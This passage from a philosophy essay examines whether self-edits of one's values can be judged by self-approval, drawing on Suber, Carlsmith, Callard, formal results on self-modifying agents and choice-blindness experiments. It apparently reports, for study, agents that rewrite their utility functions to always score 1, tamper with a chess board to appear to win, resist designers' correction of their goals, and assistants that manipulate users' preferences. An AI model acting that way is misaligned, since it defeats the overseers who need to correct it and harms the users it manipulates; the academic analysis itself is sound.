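Suber is relaxed about such sequences when the only person at risk is the one who changes. He thinks that if a machine consents to each step beforehand, there is little basis left for condemning the outcome. Many sane adults are happy to have become people their younger selves would have deplored. He compares forcibly restoring a machine to its earlier state with "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim, on the ground that the Methodist would never have agreed to convert.

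He may well be right that outsiders shouldn't interfere, but that doesn't answer Ana's question of whether to rely on her own approval. A friend can respect her decision to make edit C without believing that the decision shows the edit was a good idea.

In a note, Suber allows an exception. If a machine pursues one desire until another seems better, but has the second only because of amateur surgery it performed on itself while pursuing the first, we could treat consent based on the second desire as the result of mistake or coercion. In one of his examples, a machine tries to cure its migraines, botches the operation and ends up compulsively bringing them on, though they hurt as much as ever. If it then consented to an edit that gave it more migraines, we could reasonably ignore its consent. Suber contrasts such accidents with the case of a machine that seeks joy and decides along the way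 that tranquillity is better, which he classes as learning.

The exception doesn't cover Ana, because Edit B was not botched and did exactly what she expected. Extending it to every desire that an edit produces would void too many endorsements. Suppose an emulated man deletes his terror of surgeons and then consents to repairs he had been putting off for years. He consents only because of the edit, yet his consent seems better than his earlier refusals. To treat his case differently from Ana's, we have to say that his terror was distorting his judgment while her disapproval was informing hers. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about the two attitudes, and we can't make it by asking who approved what and when.

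### Too many standards approve of themselves

Hume hoped to test a moral sense by applying it to itself. Self-editing exposes a general weakness in such tests, which is easiest to see with a little mathematics.

Let V be everything a mind values, and let R(V) be the values that the mind would choose to have after reflecting on V. If R(V) = V, then V is a fixed point of R and the mind is reflectively stable, meaning that it would not choose to change its values after reflecting on them. A test of self-approval checks whether this equation holds. Many different sets of values could satisfy it, though, so a mind that passes learns only that its values are one of those sets. Similarly, someone who knows only that a number equals its own square can't tell whether the number is 0 or 1.

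Ana after edit B is content with her craving, and she is content with being content. A wholeheartedly modest administrator would be just as content with her modesty. Each judges her own standard by that same standard, approves of it, and thinks the other has gone wrong. Suber describes a similar conflict between a machine, Hal 1.0, and its modified copy, Hal 1.1, each of which wants to erase the other. Asking both whether they approve of themselves won't settle which one is right.

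Self-approval may even favour the wrong candidate. Before edit B, Ana is torn and tempted to change, so her original attitudes aren't a fixed point. An editor who knows about the test can design values that pass it easily and are also robust. The squaring function illustrates this too. Repeatedly squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, then about 0.66, then about 0.43, and so on towards 0. Both 0 and 1 are fixed points, but repeated squaring magnifies a small nudge away from 1 and shrinks a small nudge away from 0. Decent values held with some doubts may be like 1, and an editor would aim for something like 0.

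The test of whether values approve of themselves has some use, because some standards fail it, as Hume thought the understanding did. Failure gives a mind a reason to reexamine its values, but passing is very little evidence that they are good.

Anthropic's language model Claude, whose values come from training, is a current example. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) hope that Claude will endorse its core values on careful reflection. But they also want it not to undermine human oversight, even when it is confident in its reasoning, because training could have left it with harmful values.

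### What an idealized Ana would endorse

If neither the present Ana nor the edited Ana can settle the matter, perhaps a better version of her could. Many philosophers have held that what is valuable for a person depends on what she would value under ideal conditions, for example if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought everything through. On this approach, Ana should make an edit only if her idealized self would endorse it. The editor can't change what she would have approved of if she had reflected perfectly from her original attitudes, even if he changes what she approves of today.

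Idealization works well when Ana's mistake is about facts. If she wants to punish the surgeon because she wrongly thinks he lied about her budget, a fully informed Ana would drop the idea. It is much less clear how idealization should resolve a conflict between things she cares about.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and a lead author of Claude's constitution, has long been drawn to the idealizing view but argues that it can't supply a single authoritative standard. If people had a utility function in their heads, an idealizer could keep it fixed and improve everything else. But human values are tangled, and the idealizing procedure is supposed to make them coherent. Different procedures may well give different outputs, and since the output defines what is valuable for the person, nobody can check it against an independent answer.

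Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too has to decide whether his idealized self reads it. If reading it counts as gaining insight, he is already an egoist without knowing it. If it counts as brainwashing, his idealized self should not read it. After reading it, he would be sure he had gained insight, whether or not he had.

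One procedure might give Ana a thousand years alone with a good library, and another might give her a thousand years among colleagues she admires. Byrnes's account of where second-order desires come from suggests that she could emerge from the first indifferent to recognition, and from the second convinced that wanting it is vulgar or charming, depending on her colleagues. Whoever specifies the procedure also has to decide whether Ana may edit herself during it. If she may, she can make edits B and C on the way to becoming ideal. If she may not, somebody has already decided that direct editing is a poor way to improve one's values, which is part of what Ana wanted to find out.

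Carlsmith objects to letting Ana choose the procedure because people are as conflicted about procedures as about everything else, and because her present views about procedures would become impossible to criticize. Letting the idealized Ana choose is circular, and almost any procedure could pass. He points out that someone could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips and make you regard the brainwashing as seeing the light. Adding more checks doesn't help either, because there is no obvious place to stop. If ten copies of Ana reflecting for a thousand years would be good, a hundred copies reflecting for a million years would seem better.

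Carlsmith still sees some use for idealization. Even if his possible ideal selves disagree about a great deal, he expects hardly any of them to want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so he would be making a mistake if he wanted to. He suggests treating such selves as advisers rather than authorities. The adviser he trusts most readily is a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere and has unlimited patience, but is not much cleverer than he is and can't directly modify itself.

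Used this way, idealization would give Ana a partial check. If she can't think of any sensible way of becoming wiser that would lead her to approve an edit, she should refuse it. This may rule out the cruder forms of edit C. It probably won't rule out edit B, since some wiser versions of Ana would keep the disapproval and others would be glad to lose it. Carlsmith thinks that in such cases a person has to choose what to be, and no procedure can make that choice for her.

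### Making new values without losing the thread

Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, asks how anyone could give herself a new value. She groups Frankfurt, Watson and Korsgaard together as theorists of self-endorsement, and argues that no one can give herself a new value by endorsing it. Suppose Ana had just three values: her patients' health, fairness and modesty. If she asks whether modesty is valuable, the value she already places on it will count in its favour. She could set modesty aside and ask whether someone who valued only health and fairness should also value it. But she isn't that person, so even if the answer is no, it doesn't tell her what to do.

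Ana could still notice that one of her values fits badly with the rest and set out to change it. Here Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Either the new value follows from the old ones or it doesn't. If Ana starts to care about recognition because famous hospitals attract donations, and donations help patients, she has only worked out what her concern for patients already required, and hasn't created anything. If she starts to care about it for no reason connected with her earlier values, the change merely happened to her, by accident or through someone else's influence. The same dilemma applies to how she came to care about patients, and if we keep going back, we eventually reach an infant who was in no position to create anything.

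The first half of the dilemma doesn't undermine the endorsement check. Ana wants edit A because of values she already has, so it doesn't need to make her into someone new. Callard agrees that people's values give them proper authority to accept or reject their desires, motives and habits. The problem arises only when they try to judge the values themselves, because the self doing the judging has no special advantage over the self that would result. This distinction is about right for Ana's edits. She can rely on the check when she edits her desires, motives or habits, but much less when she edits the values she uses to judge them.

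Callard thinks people can acquire new values by their own efforts, a process she calls aspiration. For example, someone visits Osaka for unrelated reasons, eats extraordinarily well, and suspects there is more to food than he had realized. He can't yet taste the distinctions that a connoisseur enjoys, so he doesn't fully know what he is after. He reads, practises, imitates people who know more, and keeps going when it is dull. Years later he can say this was what he wanted all along, though he couldn't have said so at the start.

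Strawson's dilemma assumes that if a person's earlier and later selves are rationally connected, the earlier self must supply the standard for the later one. In Callard's account, the aspirant instead treats the person he hopes to become as the authority, and regards his present tastes as a poor attempt at that person's. The new value is connected to his earlier self because he was working towards it, and it is still new because he couldn't have derived it from what he valued before.

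This is an attractive account of how people come to love music or philosophy, and it shows that judging every change by one's present values would rule out some of the best changes. But it is a risky defence against edits B and C. If the later self has the authority, the edited Ana, who adores her new appetite for praise, seems entitled to say she wanted it all along. Chuck could say the same, since he wanted to be merciless before he knew quite what it would be like, and he worked at it for years.

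Callard describes aspiration as learning, so she can reply that a person can learn only if there is something to learn, and that cruelty had no value for Chuck to discover. This seems right, but the reply depends on what is actually valuable, and Chuck's approval of himself doesn't help us find that out.

Aspiration also depends on the slow work that direct editing removes. Ana could spend two years going to concerts, or she could install a love of music overnight. At the concerts she would have many chances to notice that she was starting to hear more, or that she was only pretending to enjoy herself and should give up. If she installed the love of music, she would certainly enjoy the next concert, but she would enjoy something worthless just as much if the editor had chosen that instead.

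## Judging edits by present or future values, singly and in series

When an edit would change what a person values, she can judge it by her current values or by the ones she would have afterwards. Callard's aspirant defers to the person he hopes to become, while under the endorsement check Ana uses the attitudes she has before the edit. People without editing tools face a version of this choice too. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, ask how a student can rationally choose a course of study when the course may change which career she prefers. Computer scientists have studied the question with imaginary agents that can rewrite their own goals. These agents are much simpler than Ana, so researchers can prove where each way of judging leads.

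### An agent that chooses its next goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that acts and observes the result at each step. Its utility function then gives everything that has happened so far a score between 0 and 1. Later scores count for less, according to a discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, a score one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a score two steps away for 81%. An agent that scored 1 at every step forever would have a total of 1/(1−γ), or 10 here.

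Each action also has a second part, in which the agent picks the utility function it will have from the next step on. It can keep its current one or install any other without penalty, and it knows what each change would do.

The agent chooses the action with the highest value, Q. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating Q. In the formulas, E means expected value, h is everything that has happened up to the end of the current step, uₜ is the agent's present utility function and uₜ₊₁ is the one it is about to have. V is the value of all later steps, which depends on the agent's policy. Engineers use "policy" to mean how the agent will behave, which is different from Bratman's use of the word. The present policy is π, and the policy after the edit is πₜ₊₁.

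1. A hedonistic agent uses Q = E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γV(π)]. It scores each step by the utility function it will have just afterwards.
2. An ignorant agent uses Q = E[uₜ(h) + γVₜ(π)]. It scores every step by its present utility function, but assumes that it will carry on with its present policy whatever edit it makes.
3. A realistic agent uses Q = E[uₜ(h) + γVₜ(πₜ₊₁)]. It also scores every step by its present utility function, and it takes into account that the edit will change how it behaves.

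Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to install a utility function that gives every possible history a score of 1, since it then expects the maximum total whatever it does in the world (Theorem 14). An ignorant agent gives two plans the same value if they differ only in the edits they include, so it has no reason to make or avoid a ruinous edit (Theorem 15). A realistic agent that starts out choosing perfectly will only turn itself into agents that also choose perfectly by its original utility function (Theorem 16). It may still edit itself in harmless ways, for instance to think faster.

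The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that one of the best policies open to such an agent leaves its goals alone. That is also true of the ignorant agent, which might still damage itself because it is indifferent between that policy and others. Theorem 16 is more reassuring because it covers all the best policies.

### One edit and three verdicts

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent expects to score 0.6 at every step if it doesn't modify itself. Its total is 0.6/(1−0.9), or 6. It could instead install the view that everything is perfect. By its new values it would score 1 at every step, for a total of 10. But it would no longer have a reason to do anything useful, so suppose it would average only 0.1 a step by its old values, for a total of 1.

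| Agent | Expected total without the edit | Expected total with the edit | What it does | Actual total by its old values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Makes the edit | 1 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either | 6 or 1 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Refuses | 6 |

The ignorant agent expects 6 either way because it assumes it will work just as hard after the edit. A person makes the same mistake if she deletes her fear of failure and assumes she will still study for her exams.

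Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that discovers a bug in the text interface through which it submits moves. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program would do this and afterwards care only that nobody changed the function back. A realistic program would judge the change by its present function, which is about chess, and reject it because the new function would make it play worse.

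Steve Omohundro had argued informally for the same conclusion in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which holds that almost all goal-seeking systems will protect their utility functions from modification, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system keeps pursuing it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that would resist learning to enjoy checkers, since it would then play less chess. Theorem 16 adds the conditions that the agent must predict what it would do after an edit and judge the results by its current values.

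There are exceptions. *Rational agents have universal drives* mentions a poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Ana might similarly agree to care a little less about her patients if the hospital would otherwise replace her with someone who didn't care about them at all. These cases don't contradict Theorem 16, because the proof assumes that the world doesn't react to edits. If other people reward or punish a change of values, an agent's present values can give it good reasons to give up some of those values.

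A realistic agent may also protect its values and still cheat. Everitt and colleagues note that Theorem 16 doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board so that it appears to win. Ana could care about her patients as much as ever and still pay a technician to send her false reports of their recovery. An endorsement check on edits to her desires wouldn't apply, because she would not have edited them.

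### Values that are easier to satisfy

Anyone who judges an edit by the values it will give her has a tempting reason to choose values that the world already satisfies. The hedonistic agent is an extreme case. Edit B, which would delete Ana's disapproval of her craving for recognition, looks excellent by this standard, because she now feels ashamed when she gets the credit she craves and after the edit she could enjoy it.

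The problem also arises when one party influences another's values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for junk food. If its makers trained it to maximize her later satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly and is truly satisfied.

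Carroll and colleagues also describe Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them all the time if he became a believer. They score the first exposure at −100, because Bob still dislikes it, and each later one at +100. If each exposure is judged by the values Bob has at the time, three exposures total +100, which favors converting him. If only his final values count, a single exposure is enough to favor it, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion.

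The worry remains even when the gains and losses are counted correctly. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill that the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined taking. Arneson is married to Sam, is close to his family and friends, and loves philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would replace all these desires with others, such as a taste for mindless work and television, that would give him more satisfaction over his lifetime. Nobody is deceiving him, and his life would go very well without the pill. But if whatever gives him the most satisfaction is best for him, he should take it.

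John Rawls objected that views of this kind turn people into "bare persons", ready to abandon any attachment or loyalty when they expect more overall satisfaction from doing so. It is hard to see how Arneson could be devoted to Sam if he would give Sam up for a television schedule he enjoyed enough.

The essay distinguishes two kinds of neglect to answer the objection that people are often wrong about what is good for them, and that Arneson is neglecting the satisfaction he would get later. A teenager who smokes neglects desires she is going to have anyway, such as wanting to breathe easily at sixty. The desires Arneson neglects, to watch a lot of television, will never exist unless he takes the pill, so nobody will be disappointed about missing it if he refuses.

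The essay therefore favours "preference-affecting" views, on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people already have, but not good in itself to create new preferences and satisfy those. These views explain well what is wrong with the hedonistic agent's edit, because they imply that its new contentment can't make up for the failure of everything it used to care about.

The strict version of the view goes too far, though. Suppose depression has left an emulated man with hardly any desires. Restoring his interest in music and company would seem to benefit him greatly, but the view can count only his few remaining desires in favour of the edit. A desire to feel better may be enough, but if he has lost even that, the view gives him no reason to make the edit. A hybrid view, which the essay considers and rejects, would let new desires outweigh old ones when the gain was large enough. That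 seems more sensible for the depressed man, but it would also allow Arneson's pill if the gain from taking it were large enough.

Counting only existing preferences doesn't settle edit B either, because Ana's own preferences conflict over it.

### Mistakes that present values preserve

Judging edits by present values protects those values whether they are good or bad. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that safety from self-modification is little consolation if the original utility function is bad. Their realistic agent will resist its designers if they discover a mistake in its goals and try to correct it, because the correction would be a loss by its present goals.

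An agent that judges edits by its present values may also stop itself from learning. If its designers didn't know exactly what it should value, they might build its utility function to change as it gathers evidence. But any change will lead the agent to act in ways that its present function scores lower, so it has a reason to edit itself into an agent that never learns. Similarly, it might delete its willingness to experiment, because trying something new usually looks worse in advance than doing what has worked before.

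Carroll and colleagues call one form of this "reward lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when someone records his preferences, a system that maximizes them will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers, the system will try to convert him back. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he will state the same preference for as long as he believes the theories.

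Judging edits by present values doesn't always preserve those values. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy, but he would hate being one. Someone who acted only on his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he wanted to leave. If Derek could edit himself, he could also delete his ability to quit. His later misery would count only to the extent that he cares about it now.

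Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which values should count, including the values a person would have developed without any influence, and find serious problems with all of them. One of their own proposals allows an influence only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could develop. Alice's assistant would fail this test, since her original self would be horrified. But the test is already so strict that in some of their examples it permits only doing nothing, and it would be even stricter for an emulation. If Ana can edit herself into anyone, she could become someone who loves revenge, and that person would object even to edit A, which deletes Ana's desire to retaliate.

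Present values still seem to be the better place to start, because almost any edit can be justified by the values it creates. The drawbacks of this approach are greatest when a person's present values are badly mistaken, as Huckleberry Finn's principles were.

### The addict who doesn't fit a single utility function

Theorem 16 is less relevant to Ana than it first appears, because Everitt and colleagues' agent has no real second-order desires. Its utility functions score only events in the world, not edits, so the agent cares which utility function it has next only because that function will affect what it does. Like Byrnes's mind that wants only to cure cancer, it has no other point of view from which to dislike its goal.

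Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug, although he wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. Suppose we give him a utility function that scores taking the drug at 5 and abstaining at 3. This explains why he takes it. But it also implies that he would refuse to delete his craving, because without the craving he would abstain and get 3 instead of 5. If we swap the numbers, he would delete the craving, but he also wouldn't take the drug.

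We could try a utility function that also scores his state of mind:

| | Craving the drug | Not craving it |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes the drug** | 5 | 0 |
| **Abstains** | 2 | 8 |

A man with this function takes the drug today and deletes the craving as soon as he can. He behaves as an unwilling addict would, but he isn't one. While the craving lasts, taking the drug is the best thing he can do by his own values, just as taking an aspirin is the best response to a headache he would rather not have. Frankfurt's addict wants to abstain now, while he is craving the drug. No single function can represent both the desire he wants to be moved by and the one that actually moves him, because abstaining would have to score higher than taking the drug in the left-hand column to represent the first, and lower to represent the second.

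A better model would use at least two rankings. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) models a person as having an ideal ranking of outcomes and a separate rule that determines which option she counts as giving up when she chooses from a menu. The model can therefore represent her preference for being someone who willingly gives up a drink for a run, rather than a run for a drink. Economists who model temptation often use one function for what a person would commit to in advance and another for what tempts her at the time.

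The instruction to judge edits by present values is ambiguous for a person who has two rankings. The unwilling addict's ideal ranking favours deleting the craving, while the ranking he acts on may favour deleting his objection to it. Frankfurt, Watson, Bratman and Korsgaard all tried to explain which ranking has authority. That question doesn't arise in Theorem 16, which assumes an agent with only one ranking.

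### Desire surfing

Ana's colleague got her to double her craving for recognition by first changing the values she would use to judge that edit. A mind can also drift this way without anyone planning it. Suber calls this "desire surfing". A machine revises its code to help it pursue desire A and, as a side effect, acquires desire B. It then revises its code to pursue B and acquires desire C. Suber sees no reason why this couldn't go on indefinitely, or why the machine couldn't end up with desires it would have found abhorrent at the start.

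He would still respect the outcome if the machine consented to each step beforehand and only the machine was at risk. One of his reasons is that stopping the surfing would mean letting the machine's earlier decisions overrule its later ones, even though it was just as competent when it made the later ones. He thinks this would hold back development. If the machine came to want things that would harm others without their consent, outsiders could step in to protect those people, but not to protect the machine from its own choices.

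But no version of the machine ever approves the whole series of edits. When it agreed to the first edit, it agreed only to pursue A, and it may never have considered C.

### Gandhi's pills

The side effects in Suber's example may come as a surprise, but *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a case in which the person understands every edit. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because, as a pacifist, he doesn't want people to die. Then someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by 1%. He accepts, because a man 99% as reluctant as Gandhi is still very unlikely to kill anyone, and the money could save lives. He then gets the same offer again and again.

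Gandhi might decide on reflection that five pills would be acceptable but six would be too many. After five pills, however, the choice about the sixth falls to a man with 95% of Gandhi's original reluctance to kill, who cares a little less about pacifism and thinks that 90% would be fine. If each successive Gandhi is willing to lose up to five more points of reluctance, he will keep taking pills until he is violent.

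Suber would allow others to restrain Gandhi before then, because he is a danger to them. But a value whose loss would harm nobody else could be lost in the same way. For example, an emulation could accept a small payment each day to love music slightly less, and end up unable to see why anyone cared about it.

Gandhi judges each pill by his present values, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does. But the realistic agent would also predict how he will choose after taking each pill. This changes the outcome, which we can work out backwards from the last pill. Suppose each pill removes one percentage point of Gandhi's original reluctance. Suppose also that at each stage he wants as much money as he can get without ending up more than five points below his level at that stage, and that he knows exactly what he will do at every later stage.

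A Gandhi with five points left will take the remaining pills, since ending at zero is within his limit. A Gandhi with six points left will refuse, because if he took one pill, his successor would take the other five, leaving him six points lower. A Gandhi with seven points left can therefore safely take a pill, knowing that he will stop at six. By the same reasoning, a Gandhi will refuse at twelve points, at eighteen, and at every further multiple of six up to 96. The original Gandhi takes four pills, collects four million dollars and stops at 96%.

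The slide therefore depends on poor foresight as well as changing values. The original Gandhi expects to stop at 95%, but once there he wouldn't stop until 90%. With perfect foresight, he doesn't need a pledge (a later section discusses pledges). But this protection is fragile. If the Gandhi at 96% mistakenly takes a fifth pill, his successors will take five more before they stop. Each will choose perfectly by his own standards, so none will see anything to repair. Sixteen such mistakes, one at each stopping point above zero, would take him all the way down.

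Some philosophers think a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice looks fine. Thoma discusses one such proposal by the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, who thinks that, unless something unexpected happens, a rational person shouldn't end up in a worse category of outcome than she could have reached. Many decision theorists disagree and think that rationality applies only to what a person prefers at each moment. On their view, none of the Gandhis needs to have been irrational.

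Andreou's rule fits Gandhi's predicament well at first. He would put a life of pacifism with a few million dollars and mass murder in different categories, and he could see that one series of choices leads from the first to the second. But her rule is for people with disorderly preferences, and Gandhi is replacing his. The man he has become at 40% may sort the outcomes differently, and by his categories he may have done very well. Someone still has to decide to judge the outcomes by the original Gandhi's categories.

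### Small errors by an imperfect chooser

Real minds choose imperfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove that in the worst case even a nearly perfect agent is far less safe than the perfect agent in Theorem 16.

They consider an agent whose first choice is at most a small amount ε worse than the best choice available, counting all the later consequences with the usual discounting. By step t, such an agent may have edited itself so badly that its expected loss from then on, by its original values, is as large as

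min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

To prove the bound, suppose the agent expects to lose an amount δ from step t onwards. Discounted to step 1, this loss is γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent's first choice can lose at most ε, so γ^(t−1) × δ is at most ε, and δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). The second term, 1/(1−γ), also limits the loss because it is the most the agent could have had.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99. The most the agent could ever have is 100, so its first choice is within a ten-thousandth of perfect. The bound grows about tenfold every 229 steps:

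| Step | Largest possible expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 230 | 0.1 |
| 459 | 1 |
| 688 | 10 |
| 918 | 100 |

The agent could lose everything at about step 918, or after two and a half years if each step is a day. Heavier discounting makes this happen sooner. With γ at 0.9 and ε still at 0.01, the maximum is 10, and the bound reaches it at step 67.

Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is close to the real worst case by constructing an agent that nearly reaches it. At each step, the agent can take an action worth 1 or an action worth 0. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, it could take the action worth 1 for 917 steps, while editing itself at each step into a successor one step closer to going wrong. From step 918 on, it would take the action worth 0 forever. Discounted to the first step, this loss lowers the plan's value by slightly less than 0.01, so the plan counts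 as nearly perfect.

If the agent truly cared that little about the distant future, it would have nothing to regret. But Tětek and colleagues point out that designers often include discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. A person may also neglect the distant future without meaning to. Ana might think carefully about how an edit would affect her next year but barely consider how it would affect the edits she makes in ten years, even though she would be appalled to learn where those later edits led.

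An agent that made errors of the same size but couldn't edit itself would do much better. If each of its choices is within 0.01 of the best one available, its expected loss from any later step is also at most 0.01. Self-editing is dangerous because an agent that chooses slightly badly can turn itself into one that chooses much worse.

Mistaken knowledge doesn't get worse over time in this way. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor. If an agent's utility function is off by at most ε at each step, the agent can lose at most 2ε/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. With an ε of 0.01 and a γ of 0.99, that limit is 2, and it stays the same at every step. A realistic agent judges every edit perfectly by its slightly wrong values, and by those values a successor with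 worse ones would be a loss. It refuses to create that successor, so its original error doesn't grow, but for the same reason it doesn't correct the error either.

An error that doesn't grow can still be large from the start. If the agent's beliefs about what will happen next are off by up to 0.01 at every step, the corresponding limit is about 99.5 out of 100, because small prediction errors add up over a long future even if the agent never edits itself.

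All these figures are limits on what could happen, and Tětek and colleagues say their results don't imply that every such agent will do this badly. The agent that lost everything at step 918 had to put off all its errors until discounting had made them look trivial. Random errors, or errors that sometimes cancelled out, might do far less damage. The model also leaves out anyone who could notice the decline and correct it. But Tětek and colleagues suspect that more realistic models would show a similar pattern over long periods, and an emulation might make many edits. Being almost perfectly careful today therefore doesn't guarantee that Ana will be safe later, though the result gives no estimate of her chances.

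The more comforting result about knowledge covers mistakes about the world and about what is valuable, but the agents in the model always know what an edit will do to them, and Ana might not. If she tried to delete her desire to retaliate and accidentally weakened her concern for fairness too, she would judge her next edit by a standard she had never meant to adopt.

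## What experiments show about how reliable endorsement is

Everitt and colleagues' agents always know their own utility functions, but Ana has to ask herself what she values, and the second step of the endorsement check relies on her answer. Psychologists have tested how reliable such answers are in ordinary people, who could not edit themselves. More recently, researchers have run related tests on language models, whose internal states they can already alter directly.

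### Arguing for answers they never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether a government may monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The experimenter then asked them to read a few of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a lightly glued slip had come off the first page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two statements they had rated. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

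Participants detected about 47% of the reversals, including a few that they didn't correct but claimed to have noticed when they were questioned afterwards. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one, a failure to notice that psychologists call "choice blindness". Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations, and all three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at detecting reversals than the rest. Even when someone had chosen an endpoint of the scale, so that the change turned complete agreement into complete disagreement or vice versa, almost a third of the reversals went undetected.

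Suppose a technician shows Ana a form on which she supposedly agreed, last month, that she would be better off if she didn't disapprove of her craving for recognition. She might sincerely explain why she thinks so, and then approve edit B, which deletes the disapproval. Her fluent explanation would be weak evidence that she held the view before someone attributed it to her. The experiment doesn't show that she has no real views, though, since people mostly defended their original positions when their answers had not been altered.

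The false answers can also last. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which 140 and then 232 people took political surveys on a tablet. Each person then went over four answers with the experimenter, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the scale. Some participants only had to confirm their answers, while others also had to give reasons. In both experiments, participants accepted about half of the reversals. Everyone answered the same questions again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table gives the share of answers that had by then moved to the opposite side from the original, with the first experiment before the slash and the second after it.

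| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals the person accepted | 73% / 67% | 41% / 47% |
| Reversals the person corrected | 10% / 6% | 10% / 8% |
| Answers left alone | 11% / 13% | 12% / 17% |

The top row exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept reversals of opinions they had been less sure about, and those opinions might have drifted anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the untouched ones is fairer, since the software chose at random which to alter. By that comparison, the false feedback moved people by about 12 or 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes, and by about 5 to 7 points after a week. The change was modest, but the experimenter had offered no argument for the new position. An editor could weaken Ana's disapproval before proposing any edit by asking her to explain an answer she never gave.

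It is less clear whether anyone can shift a person's larger commitments this way. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried it in the last stretch of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. They altered an average of 6.8 out of 12 policy answers for each of 113 people, so that the total favoured the coalition each person opposed. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the wrong camp. Their voting intentions then moved by an average of 16 points out of 100 towards the false result, compared with less than 2 points among 47 people whose answers the experimenters left alone. 10% switched sides completely, and another 19% went from having a preference to being undecided. (The headline figure, that 48% were open to switching, also counts the 12% who were undecided before and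 after.)

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the trick before Argentina's 2015 presidential election and got a different result. The 56 people they interviewed in person noticed only 40% of the alterations they discussed, but nobody who favoured a candidate changed their mind. Among the 3,106 people who finished an online version, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, against 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of those interviewed in person felt too strongly to vote for the other party, and others said the questions hadn't touched on their real political beliefs.

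Ana might therefore be easy to mislead about one attitude but still refuse an edit that she saw as changing her whole outlook. This protection is limited, because an editor can present the edits one at a time.

The online participants also felt less confident about altered answers, even those they did not correct. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. If they are right, Ana could treat a vague unease about a proposal as a reason to stop. But the software had moved every altered answer to a point just past the middle of the scale, and people may feel less confident about lukewarm opinions even when nobody has altered them.

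### Noticing and saying nothing

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspect that many people notice when their choice is switched but keep quiet. They had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs 30 times. Eight times, the computer then displayed the rejected photograph, and participants had to explain their choice. Participants objected to 56% of the switches. Afterwards, they learned about the trick and had to pick out the switched pairs. They identified 83% of the switches they had not objected to, and on average each wrongly picked fewer than one pair. Pupils widen with surprise, and participants' pupils widened more for switched photographs than for the others, whether or not they objected. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons.

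This is strong evidence about photographs on a screen, but it applies less well to the moral survey, where very few people said afterwards that they had noticed a switch without mentioning it. Someone who had merely been polite would also have little reason to repeat the false answer on a new questionnaire a week later. In the same experiment, some people may miss a switch while others notice it and say nothing. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people online to choose between pairs of AI-written answers, then switched some of their choices. The participants let 91% of the switches pass, but nine people who had never objected could describe the manipulation when asked about it later in a questionnaire.

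The right fix for an endorsement check depends on which explanation is correct. If Ana can't tell that a view isn't hers, she needs a trustworthy record of what she used to think. If she can tell but goes along with a technician who seems to know what he is doing, she needs someone to ask her outright whether this is what she wants, and it has to be easy for her to refuse. A record won't help much in that case.

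### Which desire people call the real one

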